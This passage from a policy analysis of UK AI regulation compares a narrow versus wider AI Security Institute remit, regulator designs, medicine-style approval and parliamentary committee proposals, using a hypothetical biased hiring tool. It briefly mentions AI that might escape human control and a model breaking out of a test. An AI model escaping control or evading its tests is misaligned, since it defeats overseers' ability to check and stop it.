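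The Tony Blair Institute wants something close to this. In its paper, it agrees with the Ada Lovelace Institute that safety is not a property of a model alone. It wants AISI to have a mandate to share relevant information with regulators, who could also draw on AISI's tools and access to models. It cautions against describing AISI's role solely in terms of national security, though the government described the role in roughly that way five months later.

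### The condition on which the defence rests

Most of these arguments are about who should do the work, so they depend on someone else doing whatever AISI leaves out. If AISI ignores bias to free its scarce experts for other work, and nobody else examines bias either, that choice harms the people a biased system turns down. A regulator may be better suited to examining bias, but that doesn't help these people if it never opens a case.

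The Tony Blair Institute argues that a bill confined to frontier safety is justified only if the government also gives existing regulators more money and publishes a plan to close the known gaps within the same parliament. It noted that ministers had so far set aside £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills, compared with £400 million for AISI to the end of the decade. The same conditions should apply to AISI's remit, because limiting the institute to frontier safety leaves the same people unprotected as limiting the law would.

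Britain only partly meets the condition, because other bodies have authority over most of these harms but few actively supervise areas such as recruitment and benefits. AISI can't close that gap, since it doesn't control regulators' budgets or the law. The defence therefore depends on ministers closing it, a duty they didn't mention when they narrowed AISI's remit.

Only the argument from irreversibility could justify a narrow AISI with nobody covering the rest. Even then, a minister would have to believe that the probability of catastrophe is near the top of the plausible range, that AISI's tests substantially reduce it, and that adding a modest amount of work on bias would seriously weaken those tests. The 2026 findings make the first belief easier to hold for cyberattacks but offer little support for the third.

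Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes should publish their order of priorities, the criteria behind it and the areas they plan to address next. AISI could also name the public body responsible for each subject it leaves out. If it found that no body was responsible for discrimination by frontier models, ministers would have to appoint one or explain why none was needed.

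## What the critics propose instead

The defence of a narrow AISI depends on someone else dealing with the harms it leaves out. Critics have suggested several ways to arrange that, most of which combine parts of three designs. A government could widen AISI's remit, keep AISI specialised but tie it to sectoral regulators, or create a separate regulator that uses AISI's evidence.

| | Wider AISI | Specialised AISI tied to regulators | Separate regulator |
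|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | AISI, on more subjects | AISI tests models and helps regulators to test products | AISI and independent evaluators |
| Who decides what to do about a fault | The developer, as now | The regulator for that field | The new regulator, within limits set by ministers or Parliament |
| Harms covered | Whatever ministers put in the remit | Harms in fields with an active regulator | Whatever the new law names |
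| Powers | None | Existing powers, plus any that Parliament adds | To demand access, set conditions, and stop or suspend a system |
| What could fail | Ministers narrow the remit again, or developers ignore the findings | Nobody covers recruitment or benefits, or the regulator has no money | The law arrives late, covers only frontier models, or asks one body to know every field |

Widening AISI's remit would be the quickest change for ministers to make. Kyle removed bias from the remit with an announcement, and a successor could restore it the same way, but a later minister could just as easily remove it again. A wider remit also wouldn't give anyone the power to make developers fix the problems AISI finds. If AISI found that a popular chatbot gave women worse career advice than men, it could tell the developer and publish the result, but the developer could leave the chatbot unchanged.

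Tying AISI to the sectoral regulators would make its expertise available to people who know a particular field and can already enforce the law there. It would help most where the regulator is already strong, as in finance, and least in recruitment and benefits, where no regulator has clear overall responsibility. According to Computer Weekly, the message of February's hearing with three regulators was that more money and closer cooperation are needed. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that Sophie Sheldon, a partner at the law firm Simmons & Simmons, sees growing support for the view that this patchwork of regulators is struggling to keep pace.

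A separate regulator could stop a dangerous release, and AISI could go on giving technical advice without having to defend legal decisions in court. But if the regulator relied on AISI for evidence and AISI tested only for cyberattacks and weapons, the regulator would have no findings on discrimination, however broad its legal duties were. To address documented harms, a new regulator would therefore need either its own testers or an AISI with a wider remit.

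Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), writing for the law firm Brabners in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single regulator for every sector might impose one-size-fits-all rules and lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and legal services.

### Approval on the model of medicines

In *Safety first?* (May 2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that AISI work with sectoral regulators on ways to test finished products for particular uses, and that Parliament give both AISI and those regulators legal powers.

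For the testing, the institute suggested looking at software the government was itself trying out, such as Red Box, an AI assistant for civil servants. AISI could study the tool's risks and its effects on the officials who used it. This work would help AISI examine the people and decisions around a model, and cover systems far from the frontier. The institute thus proposed widening AISI's remit as well as tying it to regulators.

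It asked for the following powers:

- To make companies provide their models, training data and documentation, including estimates of energy and water use and information about labour practices.
- To block the release of models or products that appear too unsafe. Its example was voice cloning, which criminals already use for fraud.
- To remove unsafe products from the market.

Information about energy use and labour practices does little to help a regulator judge whether a model is dangerous. The regulator would need it only if Parliament also wanted it to deal with the wider social harms of AI, which would be a much bigger job.

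The institute took the idea of approval from the regulation of medicines. A drug company must meet a regulator's standards for quality and clinical trial evidence. The company may help choose which outcomes the trials measure, but the regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. The institute compared AISI to a body that tests drugs by the manufacturer's own standards and has no power to refuse them. The comparison is unfair about the standards, because AISI writes many of its own tests, but it is right that AISI has no power to refuse approval.

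A medicines regulator also checks whether a drug works and rejects it if it doesn't. AISI's tests mostly include no such check. Under the regulator's rule, a company selling hiring software would have to show that the people the software selects do the job well. Without that evidence, there would be no benefit to weigh against the risk of discrimination.

Approval suits products better than general-purpose models, which lack the stated use and dose that a drug has. Ludlam and colleagues point out that companies never release AI in a final version, so an approval would soon be out of date unless changes to the system triggered a new assessment.

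The Ada Lovelace Institute thought Britain could make access to models a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people, though it also wanted to align the rules with American and European partners. But a developer can avoid the condition by not selling the model in Britain, and a British law can't override an instruction from Washington. In July 2026 researchers told MPs that Britain cannot rely on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A day later the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies". A legal right of access would therefore work better for models that companies already want to sell in Britain than for new models they are still keeping in their home country.

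The institute put the cost of an established safety regulator at more than £100 million a year, and thought that regulating AI might cost more because of the skills and computing power needed. AISI's £66 million a year pays mainly for research and testing and doesn't cover inspectors, lawyers or approval decisions, so a full system would probably need much more than the extra £34 million that would bring AISI's budget to £100 million. The institute suggested that the industry could pay through fees or levies, as drug companies and banks do. This would spare taxpayers, but a regulator of frontier models might depend on a handful of developers for its income.

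### How the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint changed

On 13 July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a report calling for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release, and intervene when someone identifies a harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but objected that AISI still relied on voluntary cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action, which left a gap between identifying risks and preventing them.

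The powers the institute proposed had hardly changed. In 2024 it had called AISI's inability to block a release or set conditions on it the "central problem" with the voluntary system. That complaint followed a long criticism of AISI's tests, and the institute wanted AISI itself to hold some of the powers. By 2026 it wanted a regulator to have them, and it praised AISI's technical ability.

The main complaint had therefore shifted somewhat, from what AISI studies to what anyone can do with its findings. But MLex's summary is only two sentences long, and two months earlier the institute was still concerned about the difficulty of measuring effects on society, so the shift doesn't show that the institute had stopped caring about how products behave in use.

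AISI's development probably explains part of the change. Its tests had improved much since 2024, so they were harder to criticise. It had also stopped focusing on bias, so giving it the power to block releases would have created a regulator mainly for security threats.

People outside civil society can more easily share the newer complaint, that AISI might find a dangerous model and be unable to stop its release. Someone who fears engineered epidemics has as much reason to worry about this as the Ada Lovelace Institute does. But Parliament could satisfy this complaint by giving the new regulator powers over dangerous capabilities alone, which would not help people whom biased systems turn down.

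### What two parliamentary committees recommended

Two committees called for new legislation in the autumn of 2026. Both wanted a body with the power to stop unsafe systems, but they were responding to different harms.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, reported on 14 September. It concentrated on discrimination, privacy, and people's ability to challenge decisions made about them. It found that existing law applies to AI mainly when a system is deployed, which puts the responsibility on whoever uses the system rather than whoever designed it.

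The committee recommended an AI bill for all sectors, with heavier duties for riskier systems, and a single oversight body set up by law. According to Mondaq, this body would:

- take complaints and concerns about AI from anyone
- test systems, and approve high-risk ones before anyone supplies or uses them
- ban a system, or order its withdrawal from the market, if the risk is unacceptable
- publish mandatory codes of practice and penalise companies that break them
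- order remedies in individual cases without prohibitive costs for the person affected

The last of these would have helped the Uber Eats driver, who could not afford a court case by himself. The families who wrongly lost child benefit might have gained less, since an AI law may not cover a simple comparison of claims with travel records. The committee's proposal to strengthen data-protection rules on automated decisions would have given them a better chance. The committee wants the law to make clear that a "human in the loop" does not by itself count as meaningful human involvement, and that people must get enough information to challenge a decision.

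Besides addressing discrimination, the committee proposed banning the development of AI so powerful that it might escape human control. It also proposed establishing AISI in law and requiring developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing. Britain would then have two public bodies that test AI. The bill would have to specify which one checks frontier models for bias, because otherwise each might leave the job to the other.

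The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. The committee worried mainly about attacks, loss of control, and models that cannot be recalled once copied. The report's opening pages cite the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on hostile actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons.

The committee's proposed regulator could demand independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training, and suspend services already in use. According to the Society for Computers & Law, developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee also wants new assessments after material changes to a system, mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, and protection for whistleblowers.

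These duties would fall on the developers of "designated high-risk systems", so they would cover a hiring tool or a benefits chatbot only if someone designated it high-risk. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, so its plan might cover a lot of discrimination or almost none, depending on who is in office.

The committee does deal with rights more directly in one chapter. It lists a digital rights framework, "providing protections and remedies", among five approaches that it thinks Britain may need together. The others are:

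- targeted rules for known risks
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models
- an international convention

The business committee warns that rights and safety rules each have limitations by themselves, so it doesn't treat either as a substitute for the other. But its chapter on digital rights is about two pages long, while the ten gaps in safety law get 14. One of those gaps is inadequate liability and redress, and SCL reports that the committee wants effective routes to redress for individuals and clearer responsibility along the supply chain. Those changes would help people after a harm, whereas the human-rights committee would also require approval beforehand. The business committee describes its report as the first in a series, so it may return to the subject.

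### The government's position

In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers planned to give AISI binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. She described AISI's research but did not say whether the institute would get new powers.

A bill on the most powerful models was supposed to fill part of the gap. That same month, a witness told the human-rights committee that he or she feared the bill's expected scope would leave it able to do little about systems like ChatGPT that people already use. The government had described that scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to evidence published by the UK Parliament.

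By August 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, was willing to consider compulsory testing before release if circumstances changed, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He did not want to obsess about "the mechanism", and he called Britain's early access to models "really, really unique". Under voluntary access, AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In September AISI lost some of that access, which was the kind of change that Narayan had said might make him reconsider.

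Even so, he told an event at that autumn's Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build one and because its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is not the same as a ban. British copyright law also does not stop people in Britain from using a dangerous model trained in California.

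Later in October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government said it would look at using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as the operators of essential services, and not to the company whose model caused it.

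Polo's criticism of that announcement looks fair. The inspection clause that the government tabled in October goes further than anything she was responding to. If Parliament passes it, the government will have part of what critics asked for in 2024, but inspectors who found a dangerous model would still need a separate power to stop its release. In mid-November, the business committee still listed the lack of legal powers over access as one of its ten gaps.

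The two sides disagree most clearly about who should be responsible. The government prefers to regulate at the point of use, which makes sense when a fault depends on how someone uses a system, because a hospital or employer knows more about that than the developer does. It makes less sense when thousands of small firms use the same model and none of them can examine it. The human-rights committee would give duties to everyone in the chain, in proportion to their role and the seriousness of the risk. This avoids choosing one party, although each company might still assume that another has done the checking.

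### Where campaigners on catastrophic risk agree

People who fear catastrophe now support many of the powers the critics propose. ControlAI polled the public on requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, which is close to the approval system in *Safety first?*. Many AISI staff would also like more government intervention, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026. The staff are under strict non-disclosure agreements, so it is hard to tell how many agree or which measures they support.

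But the two camps want to use the powers on different systems. Campaigners against superintelligence want to prevent certain models from being built. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, introduced by an individual parliamentarian rather than the government, as the latest of several attempts to curb or control AI development. Civil-society critics want rules for the systems, many of them simple, that offices, police stations and welfare departments already use. Pausing the training of a frontier model would not help a job applicant rejected by hiring software, nor would requiring approval for that software address a model that breaks out of a test before anyone sells it.

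Breese describes British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. Under the human-rights committee's plan, one law could cover both by banning uncontrollable AI and giving individuals a cheap way to challenge unfair decisions. But a broad law takes longer to draft, and each extra subject gives opponents something else to object to. If ministers want to move quickly, they will probably start with frontier models. That would give campaigners on catastrophic risk most of what they want, while civil-society critics would have to wait for another bill.

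### Who would act on the hiring tool

The hypothetical hiring tool shows what these designs would mean for job applicants. It selected fewer people from one group because its seller had excluded applicants with long career breaks.

If ministers only widened AISI's remit, staff might test the model and find no bias, because the model itself treats both groups equally. To find the discriminatory rule, they would have to obtain the finished hiring tool and try it on realistic CVs. Hundreds of companies might sell such tools, so AISI could check only a few. If it found the rule, it could tell the seller, which might well remove it, since deleting one instruction is easy. But the seller could keep the rule if employers had asked for it.

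With AISI tied to the regulators, the Equality and Human Rights Commission could ask it to help design the test and use the commission's own powers to demand the employer's records. The commission could act even if nobody had meant to discriminate, because British law can treat a rule that applies to everyone as discrimination if it puts one group at a disadvantage and the employer can't justify it. But the commission would first need a reason to investigate, and applicants rarely know that software rejected them, let alone why. Its frozen budget also limits how many cases it can take. If it won this one, other employers might keep using the tool until they heard about the result.

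Under the business committee's plan, a separate regulator would act on hiring software only if someone had designated it as high-risk. The regulator could then require the seller to back up its claims and let an independent evaluator test the finished tool, and could suspend the tool if the seller didn't fix it. Without the designation, the regulator might correctly approve the underlying model and never look at the product.

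The human-rights committee's plan offers the applicants more. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, and if a British law did the same, the seller would need approval before selling the tool. The employer would have to tell applicants it was using AI, and a rejected applicant could complain to the oversight body, which could order a remedy. The plan would still depend on someone at that body thinking to include career breaks in the test CVs. If nobody did, the tool could go on sale with official approval, and employers would have less reason to check whom it was rejecting.
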